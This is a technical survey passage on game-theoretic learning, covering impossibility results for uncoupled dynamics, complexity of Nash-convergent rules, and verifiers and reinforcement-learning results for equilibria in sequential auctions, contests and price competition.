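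Some congestion games are easier. If each player chooses a fixed number of resources from their own list, and those resources don't have to form a route, best replies reach equilibrium in polynomially many moves. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) describes a more general result about matroids that includes this case.

In the last case, finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary finite game is PPAD-hard, and multiplicative weights doesn't always converge. But multiplicative weights fails to converge even in matching pennies, which is easy to solve, so the hardness of the general class didn't cause that failure.

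### Players who know only their own payoffs

Some obstacles to learning would remain even with unlimited computing power. Once the equilibrium $x^*$ of a game is known, the rule $\dot x=x^*-x$ always converges, because it moves everyone straight towards $x^*$. But to follow it, each player needs to know everyone's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a dynamic "uncoupled" if each player's adjustment depends only on the current strategies and that player's own payoff function. The gradient update in self-play is uncoupled.

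Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. One of their examples has three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for playing heads when the player they want to differ from plays tails, 1 for playing tails when that player plays heads, and nothing for a match.

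Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ plays heads. In equilibrium all three players randomise, so heads and tails must be equally good for player 1, which requires $a_1(1-x_2)=x_2$. Player 2's equilibrium probability therefore depends on player 1's payoffs, and in the same way player 1's depends on player 3's. If every $a_i$ is 1, all three play heads with probability 0.5. If $a_3$ rises to 1.5, player 1's equilibrium probability rises to 0.6, while the others stay at 0.5.

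Suppose some uncoupled rule converges in all these games. When $a_3=1.5$, the equilibrium is $(0.6,0.5,0.5)$, so no player moves from there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as in the original game, where every $a_i$ is 1, so player 1 must also stay put at $(0.6,0.5,0.5)$ in that game. The same reasoning works for every probability near 0.5 and for each player. So in the original game, a player who drifts away from 0.5 while the others stay there never moves back.

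This prevents the convergence that Hart and Mas-Colell require, in which small disturbances around the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate. Consider the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how player $i$'s movement responds to a change in $x_j$. Its eigenvalues are the growth rates of the disturbances. If the disturbances died out exponentially, all the eigenvalues would have negative real parts, so their sum would be negative. But their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are all zero.

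Continuous actions don't remove the problem. In their other example, two players choose points in a disk. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction from the centre as the other, but twice as far out. Further out, each player's target is also rotated around the centre, so the centre is the only equilibrium. No uncoupled dynamic of the required kind converges there either.

The proofs use smooth rules without randomness or memory, and they need a rich enough family of games. Uncoupled dynamics converge in some special families, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that knowing a game belongs to such a family can reveal the other players' payoffs, since in a zero-sum game your payoffs determine your opponent's. Symmetric auctions are similar because all bidders have the same payoff function, so we can't change one bidder's payoffs alone, the way the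 argument above changed $a_3$. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence in symmetric auctions, although it gives no reason to expect it.

Giving players memory, randomness or extra internal variables helps to a limited extent. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment randomly and recall the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, with probability 1 if one exists. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) studies gradient rules with extra internal variables. For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which the players use all their actions, some such rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby, but each such rule fails in some other game.

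### How much the players must tell each other

The known uncoupled rules that reach approximate equilibrium in general games are forms of exhaustive search. According to Babichenko and Rubinstein, players who notice they are doing badly switch to random actions until nobody is dissatisfied. With two players, 1,000 actions each and only one acceptable pair of actions, that can take on the order of a million rounds.

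Uncoupled learning can't be sped up much in general, because players have to learn about each other's payoffs through play. A choice among $N$ actions conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. So if two players, each knowing only their own payoff table, must exchange $B$ bits to find an equilibrium, uncoupled learning needs at least $B/(2\log_2 N)$ rounds. Conversely, any protocol for exchanging the bits gives an uncoupled learning rule, so the numbers of rounds and bits needed agree up to a logarithmic factor.

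Hart and Mansour showed that finding an exact equilibrium among $n$ players takes a number of bits of communication exponential in $n$. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) summarizes this result. Babichenko and Rubinstein extended the exponential bound to approximate equilibria for some constant $\varepsilon$, even when every player has only two actions. For two players with $N$ actions each, they proved a lower bound of $N^c$ for some constant $c>0$. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) brought the bounds close to the best possible.

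These theorems support Jain's point without assuming that P differs from PPAD, since they hold even for players with unlimited computing power. The difficulty lies entirely in finding the equilibrium, because if an outsider proposed a suitable one, the two players could check it by exchanging a constant number of bits, each looking only at their own payoffs.

The original two-player bound is weak for games of moderate size, because the constant $c$ may be small. If $c$ were 0.01, the bound for a million actions would be about one bit. The task is also much easier when $\varepsilon$ is large. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ at about 0.38, the number of bits needed grows only like a power of $\log N$.

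The communication bounds also assume that players don't know each other's payoffs. In an auction with a common prior, a bidder who knows the rules and the distributions of values can work out every rival's expected payoff without any communication. The bidder might still prefer to learn by trial and error, but the bounds give no reason to expect that to be slow.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

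Another obstacle comes from the shape of the set of equilibria. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove an impossibility theorem with a game that Kohlberg and Mertens devised in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

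Row 1 against column 1 is an equilibrium. The column player also earns 1 from column 3, and can shift probability from column 1 to column 3 without giving the row player a reason to move. Once all the probability is on column 3, the row player is indifferent between rows 1 and 2 and can move to row 2. The players can continue in this way through row 2 with column 2, row 3 with column 2 and row 3 with column 1, then return to the start. Every point along this path is an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

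The set of all pairs of mixed strategies, however, is a solid four-dimensional block without holes. A continuous rule cannot draw the whole block onto the loop, just as a drumskin cannot be pushed onto its rim without tearing. The proof makes this precise with the Conley index, which records the holes in a set that attracts nearby points. Because the loop has a hole and the block doesn't, the loop cannot attract every point in the block.

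The theorem covers every continuous rule without randomness or memory, however much computing each step takes. The same obstacle appears for the set of all approximate equilibria ($\varepsilon$-equilibria), with $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 on payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, for example, it appears in every game whose payoffs are close enough to those in the table, so the exceptional games are not infinitely rare.

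But Milionis and colleagues use a strict definition of "converge". They require the equilibria to be exactly the points to which play could return with tiny nudges along the way. In the game above, both players could head straight for row 1 and column 1 from wherever they start. This rule always reaches an equilibrium, but it fails their test because players who start right beside another equilibrium on the loop move away from it. The theorem therefore proves less than Pieroth and colleagues claim when they cite it to say that in some games any learning dynamic fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

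*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in a zero-sum game where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs are quadratic. The equilibria are local, meaning that no player can gain to first order by a small change. No continuous rule can leave all these equilibria fixed and also draw every starting point towards the set at a uniform rate. The theorem covers projected gradient steps, extragradient and optimistic methods, including with changing step sizes. It does not cover randomised methods or methods that settle on one selected equilibrium.

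### Convergent rules with intractable steps

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) call a learning rule Nash-convergent if play from every starting point approaches some Nash equilibrium. They call it locally tractable if the players can compute each step in time polynomial in the size of the game, even if the number of steps is exponential. Ordinary gradient steps are locally tractable but not Nash-convergent in all games, and no known rule is both.

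They concentrate on non-degenerate games. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy that uses $k$ actions has more than $k$ best replies. The loop game is degenerate because all three columns are equally good replies to row 2. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and Biggar and colleagues describe two families of Nash-convergent rules for these games.

In the first family, the players pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, so a single step reveals a line that contains it. Biggar and colleagues prove that finding the equilibria on a given line takes polynomial time. For two players, the equilibrium conditions are quadratic inequalities in the position along the line, and sorting their roots shows where all the inequalities hold. So if the players could compute one step quickly in every game, they could also compute an equilibrium quickly, and P would equal PPAD.

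Rules in the second family can lead players to any of a game's equilibria. Non-degenerate games have an odd number of equilibria, and the rule divides the space of strategies into regions around them. The game of the two friends and the cafés has three equilibria, and the dividing line is $p+q=1$. On that line the friends move towards the fair coin tosses. Elsewhere they move towards A or B, and their direction changes continuously near the line.

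For these rules, a single step can reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium. If there is only one, the line through a step from a random point passes through it. If there are several, the bending makes that line miss all of them with probability 1. Checking whether the line contains an equilibrium therefore tells the two cases apart. But deciding whether an equilibrium is unique is NP-hard, so a quick way to compute the steps would imply NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly. Theorists consider that very unlikely.

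Biggar and colleagues also have a result, not limited to these families, about rules with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in one direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium, as $\Phi$ does in congestion games. If the players could quickly compute both the steps and the Lyapunov function in every game, finding a Nash equilibrium would be a local search problem and so belong to PLS. PPAD would then equal CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, and most theorists also doubt that equality.

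Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that their impossibility result extends to non-degenerate games under complexity assumptions. Biggar and colleagues later sharpened this into an "Impossibility Conjecture", which states that if a locally tractable Nash-convergent rule exists for every game, then P = PPAD. The conjecture is still open, and a proof would apply only to rules that must work in all finite games. A rule for sequential auctions can fail in most of those games and still be useful.

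The argument at the start of this section can't prove the conjecture, because it applies only to rules that converge in polynomially many steps, and a locally tractable rule may take exponentially many. Biggar and colleagues also show why another natural approach is unlikely to work. Suppose Alice claims to have a convergent rule for a game, and Bob tries to find an approximate equilibrium by asking her polynomially many times where the rule sends a point he chooses. Alice answers with tiny steps that shift probability towards actions that do better than the player's average. Bob could have computed these steps himself, so he learns nothing from her answers. If P differs from PPAD, there are games in which he won't find an approximate equilibrium this way.

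Alice can then complete her rule so that it agrees with everything she told Bob. The rule moves straight to an equilibrium except in tiny balls around the points he asked about, where it blends into the tiny steps. Biggar and colleagues prove that play still converges from every starting point. Bob's questions therefore couldn't distinguish a convergent rule from an ordinary one that may cycle. A proof of the conjecture would probably have to use how the rule computes its steps, not only where they lead.

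## How a learned strategy is checked

A self-play run can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium. Programmers usually shrink the step size during training, which slows changes in the strategies whether or not they are near an equilibrium. In the pricing experiments of *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), one of the two learning algorithms divides its learning rate by eight every 250 iterations, so in the last quarter of the run the rate is 1/512 of its starting value.

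Larger gradient steps would not guarantee finding the best bid, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a bidder with value 1 faces a rival who bids 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. A bid just above 0.1 wins half the time and earns about 0.45 on average. Bidding slightly more costs money without winning more often, and bidding below 0.1 never wins, so no small change helps. But a bid just above 0.5 always wins and earns about 0.5. A run that stops at the lower bid leaves a utility loss of about 0.05.

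To measure that loss, we need the best reply to the others' strategies, which is a function from what the bidder knows to what it bids. In a single auction with independent values, this is easy to find because we can look for the best bid at each value separately. In a sequential auction, the first bid affects whether the bidder still takes part in the second sale and what price everyone sees, so the best first bid depends on the best second bids.

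### Finite games are easier

If the other players' strategies are fixed, a finite game becomes a decision problem for one player, who can solve it by working backwards from the last move. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) puts the computation at one pass over the game tree per player, about as much as a single iteration of a typical solver. Checking a strategy therefore takes little computation relative to the size of the tree, even where finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. But the tree can be very large. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the exact calculation barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$.

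Li and Huang also found a way to get the answer from a solver's own records. In a two-player game, the utility loss of a player's average strategy equals

$$\text{average regret} + (\text{average payoff earned during play} - \text{payoff of the average strategies}).$$

For the players who alternated between scissors and paper in the earlier rock-paper-scissors game, this gives $0+(0-(-3))=3$, the loss found there. On 64 variants of a small poker game, Li and Huang ran sixteen solvers and kept the strategies with the smallest bound of this kind. In 57 variants, the bound was small enough to prove that the true loss was below $10^{-5}$. But the method needs a finite game tree and strategies that can be averaged, and bid functions with continuous values meet neither requirement.

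In continuous games with private information, checking a learned strategy can itself be intractable. Pieroth and colleagues cite Cai and Papadimitriou's result that checking is NP-hard in the simultaneous auctions they studied, even if we tolerate a constant error. When bidders name only one number per stage, checking is instead hard because the tree of histories grows exponentially with the number of stages.

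### Lower and upper bounds

The gain from switching to any alternative strategy is a lower bound on the utility loss, because the best reply earns at least as much. Timbers and colleagues look for a good alternative by freezing the opponent's strategy and using search to help train a new learner against it. A large gain for the new learner means the frozen strategy is far from equilibrium, but a small gain could mean either that the strategy is good or that the learner is weak.

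One study tested a program that learns to exploit its opponent, using a version of two-player poker where the largest possible gain against simple opponents is known exactly. Against an opponent who plays at random, the learner found 99 per cent of the available gain, while an older method built on poker heuristics found 65 per cent. Against an opponent who always calls, the older method found 99 per cent and the learner only 69. Both methods give valid lower bounds, so one can take the larger, but in a game without an exact answer nobody would know how much of the gain is missing. The learner also exploited a Go and chess program modelled on AlphaZero, which is further evidence that strong play can be far from equilibrium.

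An upper bound has to cover strategies that nobody has tried. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) explains that however many values are checked, a larger loss may lie between them. Its method for single-round auctions therefore covers whole intervals of values.

Suppose the rival bids half their value, and our bidder bids 0.2 at every value from 0.4 to 0.5. With the bid fixed, the bidder's payoff is a straight line in the value. The best reply's payoff is the highest of many such lines, one for each possible bid, so it curves upwards and never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. The loss, which is the gap between the two payoffs, therefore can't be larger inside the interval than at both ends. It is 0 at a value of 0.4 and 0.005 at 0.5, so it is at most 0.005 throughout.

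This check works only if the bidder's own value reveals nothing about the rivals, since otherwise the payoffs are no longer straight lines. It also needs the exact best reply at each endpoint, but in practice a program estimates that reply by simulation and local search. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) object in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that the published bound leaves out the resulting errors.

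### A verifier for several stages

Pieroth and colleagues built a verifier for games with several stages, such as the two-stage sequential auction, in which earlier signals reveal information that matters later. It checks one player at a time and keeps the other players' learned strategies fixed.

1. Divide the range of values, prices and bids into a grid, normally with 64 points in each dimension. The search covers only step functions, which use one grid bid for all signals in the same cell.
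2. Draw the bidders' values at random, a few million times. For each draw, let the opponents bid as they have learned to, and try all 64 first bids for our bidder. Where the bidder loses, continue to the second auction and try all 64 second bids, which makes up to 4,096 histories per draw.
3. Start with the last stage. For each cell, meaning a combination of value, first bid and announced price, average the payoff of every second bid over the draws that landed there. Keep the best one.
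4. Go back to the first stage and do the same for the first bids, assuming the second bids just chosen.
5. Average the resulting payoff over all first-stage cells, weighted by how often the draws landed in each. Subtract the average payoff of the learned strategy in a fresh set of simulated games.

The averages in step 3 account for what the bidder can infer from the price, so no step requires a formula for that inference. If the announced price is 0.25 and the winner was bidding a third of their value, the draws in that cell are those in which the winner's value was about 0.75 and the remaining rival's was lower. Because the verifier averages over these draws, it can also handle values that are correlated across bidders.

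### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $\hat\ell_i(D,M)$ be the verifier's estimate of player $i$'s loss with grid precision $D$ and $M$ initial draws. Pieroth and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{D\to\infty}\,\lim_{M\to\infty}\hat\ell_i(D,M)\ \ge\ \sup_{\beta_i'}\,U_i(\beta_i',\beta_{-i})-U_i(\beta_i,\beta_{-i}),$$

where the supremum runs over deterministic strategies $\beta_i'$ that are Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input. The theorem assumes that

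- signals and actions come from bounded intervals,
- the opponents' strategies are Lipschitz continuous, as those of ordinary neural networks are,
- signals and nature's random draws also respond to earlier actions in a Lipschitz way,
- player $i$'s payoff is a continuous function of everything that happens in the game.

A fine enough step function closely approximates any Lipschitz strategy. A small change in one player's strategy then changes the opponents' later actions only slightly, so it has a small effect on the expected payoff. The proof multiplies the Lipschitz constants of successive stages, which shows why small early errors can grow.

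The order of the limits matters. If the grid became finer while the number of draws stayed fixed, most cells would eventually contain one draw or none. In a cell with one draw, the verifier would choose the best bid against that single recorded rival bid, which would greatly overstate the loss.

Pieroth and colleagues use an example to show why the verifier needs restrictions on the opponents' strategies. A leader picks a number, and the follower answers 1 if the number is exactly $\sqrt2$ and $-1$ otherwise. The leader's payoff is the follower's answer. The verifier tries only grid points, which are all rational, so it never tries $\sqrt2$, and the best payoff it finds on any grid is $-1$. A leader who plays 1 could gain 2 by switching to $\sqrt2$, but the verifier estimates this loss as 0.

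The follower's strategy in this example breaks the Lipschitz assumption, but a similar strategy satisfies it if its answer rises steeply from $-1$ to 1 and falls back, both within 0.001 of $\sqrt2$. The theorem then applies, and the loss can be found with a fine enough grid. But if the leader chooses from $[0,2]$ and the grid points are $\tfrac1{32}$ apart, the nearest grid point is 0.008 away from $\sqrt2$, so the estimate is still 0.

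### Payoffs that jump

The continuity assumption fails in auctions, since a bid just above the rival's wins the object and one just below wins nothing. It also fails in the first round of the elimination contest and in price competition, where the lower price takes the whole market. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover any of the three families of games that Pieroth and colleagues apply the verifier to.

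The jumps in payoff may matter little in practice. If a rival's bids are spread over an interval, a slightly higher bid wins only slightly more often, so the expected payoff is smooth even though the payoff in a single game is not. Pieroth and colleagues also point to smoothed versions of the auction rules, which make the payoffs continuous. According to Pieroth and Sandholm, that approach controls the error for single-unit auctions with independent priors.

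Pieroth and Sandholm deal with the jumps directly, in single-stage auctions. They compare the learned bids with a grid of alternatives on $N$ samples and add an error margin that holds with high probability. The grid could miss a large gain only if many rival bids fell between two neighbouring grid points. They rule this out by assuming that bids rise neither too slowly nor too quickly with the bidder's value. The sampling part of the margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. When values are interdependent, Pieroth and Sandholm group bidders with similar signals and widen the margin by how much the rivals' distribution varies within a group. They say that *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) also controls the grid error for single-item auctions, but needs the exact distribution of values, whereas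 their method needs only samples.

### What an estimate means at a finite grid

Step functions are strategies, so the best step function can't earn more than the best reply. With a fixed grid and unlimited draws, the verifier's estimate is therefore a lower bound on the utility loss, as is the gain of a newly trained learner. The estimate becomes an upper bound over Lipschitz strategies only in the limit, and the theorem doesn't show how close a 64-point grid is to that limit.

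The estimated utility loss can be negative, although the true loss can't, because a smooth learned strategy may earn more than any step function on the grid. In the two-bidder auction with uniform values, rounding values and bids to steps of $\tfrac1{64}$ lowers the best step function's utility by about 0.00004. Steps of $\tfrac1{16}$ lower it by about 0.00065, so a strategy with a true loss of 0.0006 would get an estimate of roughly zero. The effect is clearer for the follower in price competition, who wants to match the leader's price exactly. A step function sets one price for all the leader's prices in a cell, so it loses some profit or some sales. In one version of the game, the follower's estimated loss is about $-0.08$.

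With too few draws, the verifier overestimates the loss because it picks whichever bid happened to do best in the sample. A coarse grid has the opposite effect. Pieroth and colleagues tested this in the two-stage auction with three bidders who all use the equilibrium bids, so the true loss is zero. The verifier greatly overestimated the loss with few draws, while with many draws the estimate fell slightly below zero and moved towards zero as the grid became finer. A small estimate on a single grid doesn't prove that the true loss is small, because the two errors could cancel.

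Both errors are harder to reduce in games with more stages. On one graphics processor, the verifier takes about two minutes for a two-stage game and about five hours for a similar four-stage game. In the four-stage sequential auction, Pieroth and colleagues had to cut the grid from 64 points to 16 to fit the tree into memory. With 64 points, each draw would branch into almost 17 million histories instead of 65,536. There would also be too few draws per cell, because a value and three earlier prices make almost 17 million cells for every sequence of the bidder's own bids.

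*Algorithmic Predation* uses the same verifier with 32 grid points on a four-stage pricing game in which three firms can drive each other out of the market. The estimated losses are at most 0.032, so the paper treats the learned strategies as approximate equilibria. But a firm's exit makes its rivals' demand jump, so the theorem doesn't apply here either. Firms being driven out also earn so little that, in some runs, a loss of 0.01 or less is about half of what their best reply would earn. Training a new learner against the fixed strategies would be a useful second test, because a neural network isn't tied to the grid. If it gained more than the verifier's estimate, that would show the grid is too coarse.

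### Play after unexpected histories

The verifier tests for Nash equilibrium, which depends only on average payoffs at the start of the game. In the sequential auction with three bidders, nobody bids more than $\tfrac13$ for the first object in equilibrium, so a first price of 0.5 never occurs. The network still outputs second bids for that case, but they could be absurd without affecting anyone's measured loss, because a bidder who deviated and bid 0.5 would win the first object and leave before the second bids.

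*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) requires good play after every history and at every value. Its strategies are step functions of the value, so only finitely many bids, and therefore finitely many beliefs about the rivals, can arise in normal play. If someone makes any other bid, the rules for updating beliefs don't determine a belief, so the algorithm assigns one of these.

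They then prove that a bidder's loss from any point on is at most the gain from changing only the current bid, plus the largest loss at any point that could come next. If changing one bid gains at most 0.001 in each of two rounds, the total loss is at most 0.002. Within each round, they use the interval argument to cover all values. In a two-round auction with no known formula for the equilibrium, where one bidder wants both objects and two others want one each, they compute a bound of 0.000147 on the loss.

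That number is partly an estimate, because a search program approximates the best bids at the ends of the intervals. The method also assumes independent values. Computing strategies took 22 processor-core hours for the three-bidder, two-object auction and 176 for five bidders and four objects. The method checks the step functions its own algorithm produces, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network trained by self-play. One could round the network's bids to a step function, but the bound would then hold for the rounded strategy rather than the network. Thoma and colleagues suggest combining their method with deep reinforcement learning as future work.

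## What self-play finds in auctions, contests and price competition

Researchers trained networks on single-round auctions before multi-stage games, and the first difficulty was computing the gradient. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, here means differentiating the payoff of each simulated game and averaging the results. In a first-price auction, a slightly higher bid lowers a winner's payoff by exactly the increase. A losing bidder earns 0 and would still earn 0 after a tiny raise. Both slopes are correct for that one game, but neither includes the gain from winning more often. The average slope therefore keeps the cost term $-v$ from the earlier formula for how a bid function moves, but drops the fraction that balances it. Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) tried backpropagation in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, and every bidder ended up bidding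 zero at every value.

Their remedy, neural pseudogradient ascent, makes 64 copies of the network in each iteration, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and has each copy bid in about 260,000 simulated auctions. It then moves the original weights towards the copies with higher average payoffs. A copy that bids a little more wins a few more auctions, so its average payoff includes the benefit of those extra wins, which backpropagation misses. In *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues proved that the method finds local equilibria when bidders are symmetric. They relied on experiments to check whether larger changes of strategy would raise a bidder's payoff.

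Heidekrüger and colleagues tested the method on 21 single-round auctions, 18 of them with a known equilibrium, and came close to the equilibrium payoffs in all 18. With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 10, the learned bids differed from the equilibrium bids by about 0.007, which lowered the bidder's payoff by less than 0.0001. With ten bidders and normally distributed values (mean 15, standard deviation 10), the bids differed by about 1.9, but the payoff fell by only 0.017. A bidder with a low value almost never beats nine rivals, so the simulated games contain little information about what that bidder should do, and a poor bid barely lowers its payoff.

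Their largest auction had six items and six bidders, each interested in two overlapping bundles. Its equilibrium under first-price rules is unknown. After 81 minutes on one graphics processor, the estimated losses were at most 0.0015, less than 1 per cent of the bidders' payoffs. An older method, which computes best replies value by value, needed 54,384 processor-core hours for the same auction. But it kept the loss below 0.0037 at every value, whereas the network's loss reached 0.0109 at its worst value.

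The programmers first trained each of these networks to bid its full value, because a network that starts from random bids might bid zero everywhere and get stuck there.

### Learning from randomly drawn bids

For games with several stages, Pieroth and colleagues used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Their network takes in what a player knows at the current stage, such as a value, earlier bids and announced prices, and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The player's bid is a random draw from this distribution. One network handles all stages. Players in the same position can share a network; otherwise, each player trains their own.

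Because bids are random, the program can estimate the gradient without differentiating the payoff. Let $\rho_\theta(a)$ be the probability density of the action $a$ under the network's weights $\theta$. REINFORCE uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[u(a)] = \mathbb E\big[u(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log\rho_\theta(a)\big].$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of $\log\rho$ with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. So each bid pulls the mean toward it, in proportion to the bid's payoff.

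A bidder with value 0.8 whose rival bids half their value does best to bid 0.4. Suppose the network's bids have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05. A bid of 0.35 wins with probability 0.7 and earns 0.45 when it wins, for an average of 0.315. Multiplying by the factor $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which is 20, gives an average pull of $+6.3$. A bid of 0.25 wins half the time and earns 0.55 when it wins, for an average of 0.275. Its factor is $-20$, so its average pull is $-5.5$. If the two bids are equally likely, the average pull is $+0.4$, which equals the slope of the expected payoff $2b(0.8-b)$ at 0.30 and moves the mean towards the best bid.

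The two pulls are much larger than their average, so the estimate is noisy unless the program plays many games. PPO reduces this noise with a second network that predicts a player's expected payoff in each situation. If the prediction here is 0.3, the program subtracts it from both payoffs, and the pulls become $+0.3$ and $+0.5$, which still average 0.4. PPO also limits how far one update can move the strategy, which keeps a lucky batch of games from badly distorting it.

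Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained on 20,000 simulated games in parallel on a single graphics processor. In the auctions and the pricing game, the standard deviation started at $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2025) report in *Technical Appendix for Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions* that they tuned the learning rate and the starting standard deviation for individual games, and that several versions of the contest needed other settings.

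### Results where the equilibrium is known

Pieroth and colleagues trained for 10,000 iterations and repeated every experiment ten times. They began each family of games with a version whose equilibrium is known, so they could compare the learned strategies directly with that equilibrium.

To judge the size of a loss, we need to know what players earn in equilibrium. In the sequential auctions, $T$ objects go to $T+1$ bidders with uniform values. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value $x$ wins nothing only if all $T$ rivals have higher values, so the bidder wins an object with probability $1-(1-x)^T$. The expected payoff rises with the value at a rate equal to this probability. Its average over all values is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{T+2}$, which is $\tfrac16$ for one object, $\tfrac14$ for two and $\tfrac13$ for four.

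In the contest with two first-round pairs, a final, and values uniform on $[1,1.5]$, a finalist with value $v$ who meets one with value $w$ earns $v^3/(v+w)^2$ in the final, or about 0.34 on average. Half the contestants reach the final, but every contestant pays a first-round bid that averages about 0.13, which leaves an average payoff of roughly 0.04. In the pricing game, Pieroth and colleagues give equilibrium payoffs of 0.79 for the leader and 2.27 for the follower.

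The table lists the PPO results, averaged over ten runs. The strategy error is the root mean square distance between learned and equilibrium actions. The next column shows how much a player loses by using the learned strategy against rivals who play the equilibrium, and the last shows the verifier's estimate of the loss against rivals who play their learned strategies.

| Game | Equilibrium payoff | Strategy error | Loss against equilibrium rivals | Verifier's estimate |
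|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, 1 stage | 0.167 | 0.0047 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| First-price auction, 2 stages | 0.250 | 0.0054 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| First-price auction, 4 stages | 0.333 | 0.0056 | 0.0000 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price auction, 1 stage | 0.167 | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price auction, 2 stages | 0.250 | 0.0068 | −0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price auction, 4 stages | 0.333 | 0.0072 | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |
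| Contest, values published | 0.04 | 0.0029, then 0.0013 | 0.0000 | −0.0003 |
| Contest, bids published | 0.04 | 0.0029, then 0.0014 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Pricing, leader | 0.79 | 0.0053 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Pricing, follower | 2.27 | 0.0059 | 0.0435 | −0.0031 |

In the auctions, a typical bid learned by PPO is within about 0.007 of the equilibrium bid, and the estimated loss is at most 1.2 per cent of the payoff. REINFORCE does somewhat worse. Its strategy error in the two-stage first-price auction is 0.0098, almost twice PPO's, and its largest estimated loss in the auctions is 0.0050, or 1.5 per cent of the payoff. PPO's strategy error barely grows between one stage and four, but REINFORCE's rises from 0.0060 to 0.0110 under first-price rules and from 0.0091 to 0.0140 under second-price rules. In the contest with published values, REINFORCE's estimated loss is 0.0013, which is about 3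 per cent of what a contestant earns because payoffs are so small.

The follower's prices are as accurate as the auction bids, but errors of the same size reduce its payoff much more. The follower wins ties, so its best reply is to match the leader's price whenever that covers its cost. At the leader's equilibrium prices, between about 0.54 and 1, customers buy more than nine units, so a follower that prices 0.005 too low gives up about 0.045 in profit. One that prices slightly too high loses the sale. The PPO follower lost 0.0435, or 1.9 per cent of its equilibrium payoff.

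The verifier did not detect this loss. The learned leader plays almost exactly the equilibrium strategy, so the follower must lose about as much against it as against the equilibrium strategy itself, yet the verifier's estimate of the loss is slightly negative. The verifier's step functions cannot match a continuously varying price either. Therefore, in versions of the pricing game without a known equilibrium, a negative estimate for the follower is weak evidence that it plays well.

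### Results where the equilibrium is unknown

Pieroth and colleagues then dropped the standard models' assumptions of identical players, independent information and risk neutrality. They modeled interdependent information in two ways. In the "mineral rights" model, named after auctions of drilling rights, the prize has the same value $v$ for everyone, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and each player sees only a noisy observation drawn uniformly from $[0,2v]$. In the affiliated model, each player's observation combines a random draw shared by all players with a separate draw of their own, and the common value is the mean of all observations. In the pricing game, the unknown quantity is the firms' common cost.

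For risk aversion, the utility $(1-e^{-\rho x})/\rho$ replaces the profit $x$, with $\rho$ equal to 0.5, 1 or 2. Only the verifier's estimates are available for these cases. Where a row covers several settings or players, the table gives the range.

| Game | Change to the model | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential auction, second-price | Mineral rights and risk aversion | 0.0015 to 0.0016 | 0.0017 to 0.0019 |
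| Sequential auction, first-price | Affiliated and risk aversion | 0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| Contest | Two strong, two weak players | 0.0026 to 0.0064 | 0.0040 to 0.0081 |
| Contest, observations published | Mineral rights | −0.0012 | −0.0017 |
| Contest, observations published | Affiliated | 0.0330 | 0.0167 |
| Contest, bids published | Mineral rights | −0.0046 | −0.0057 |
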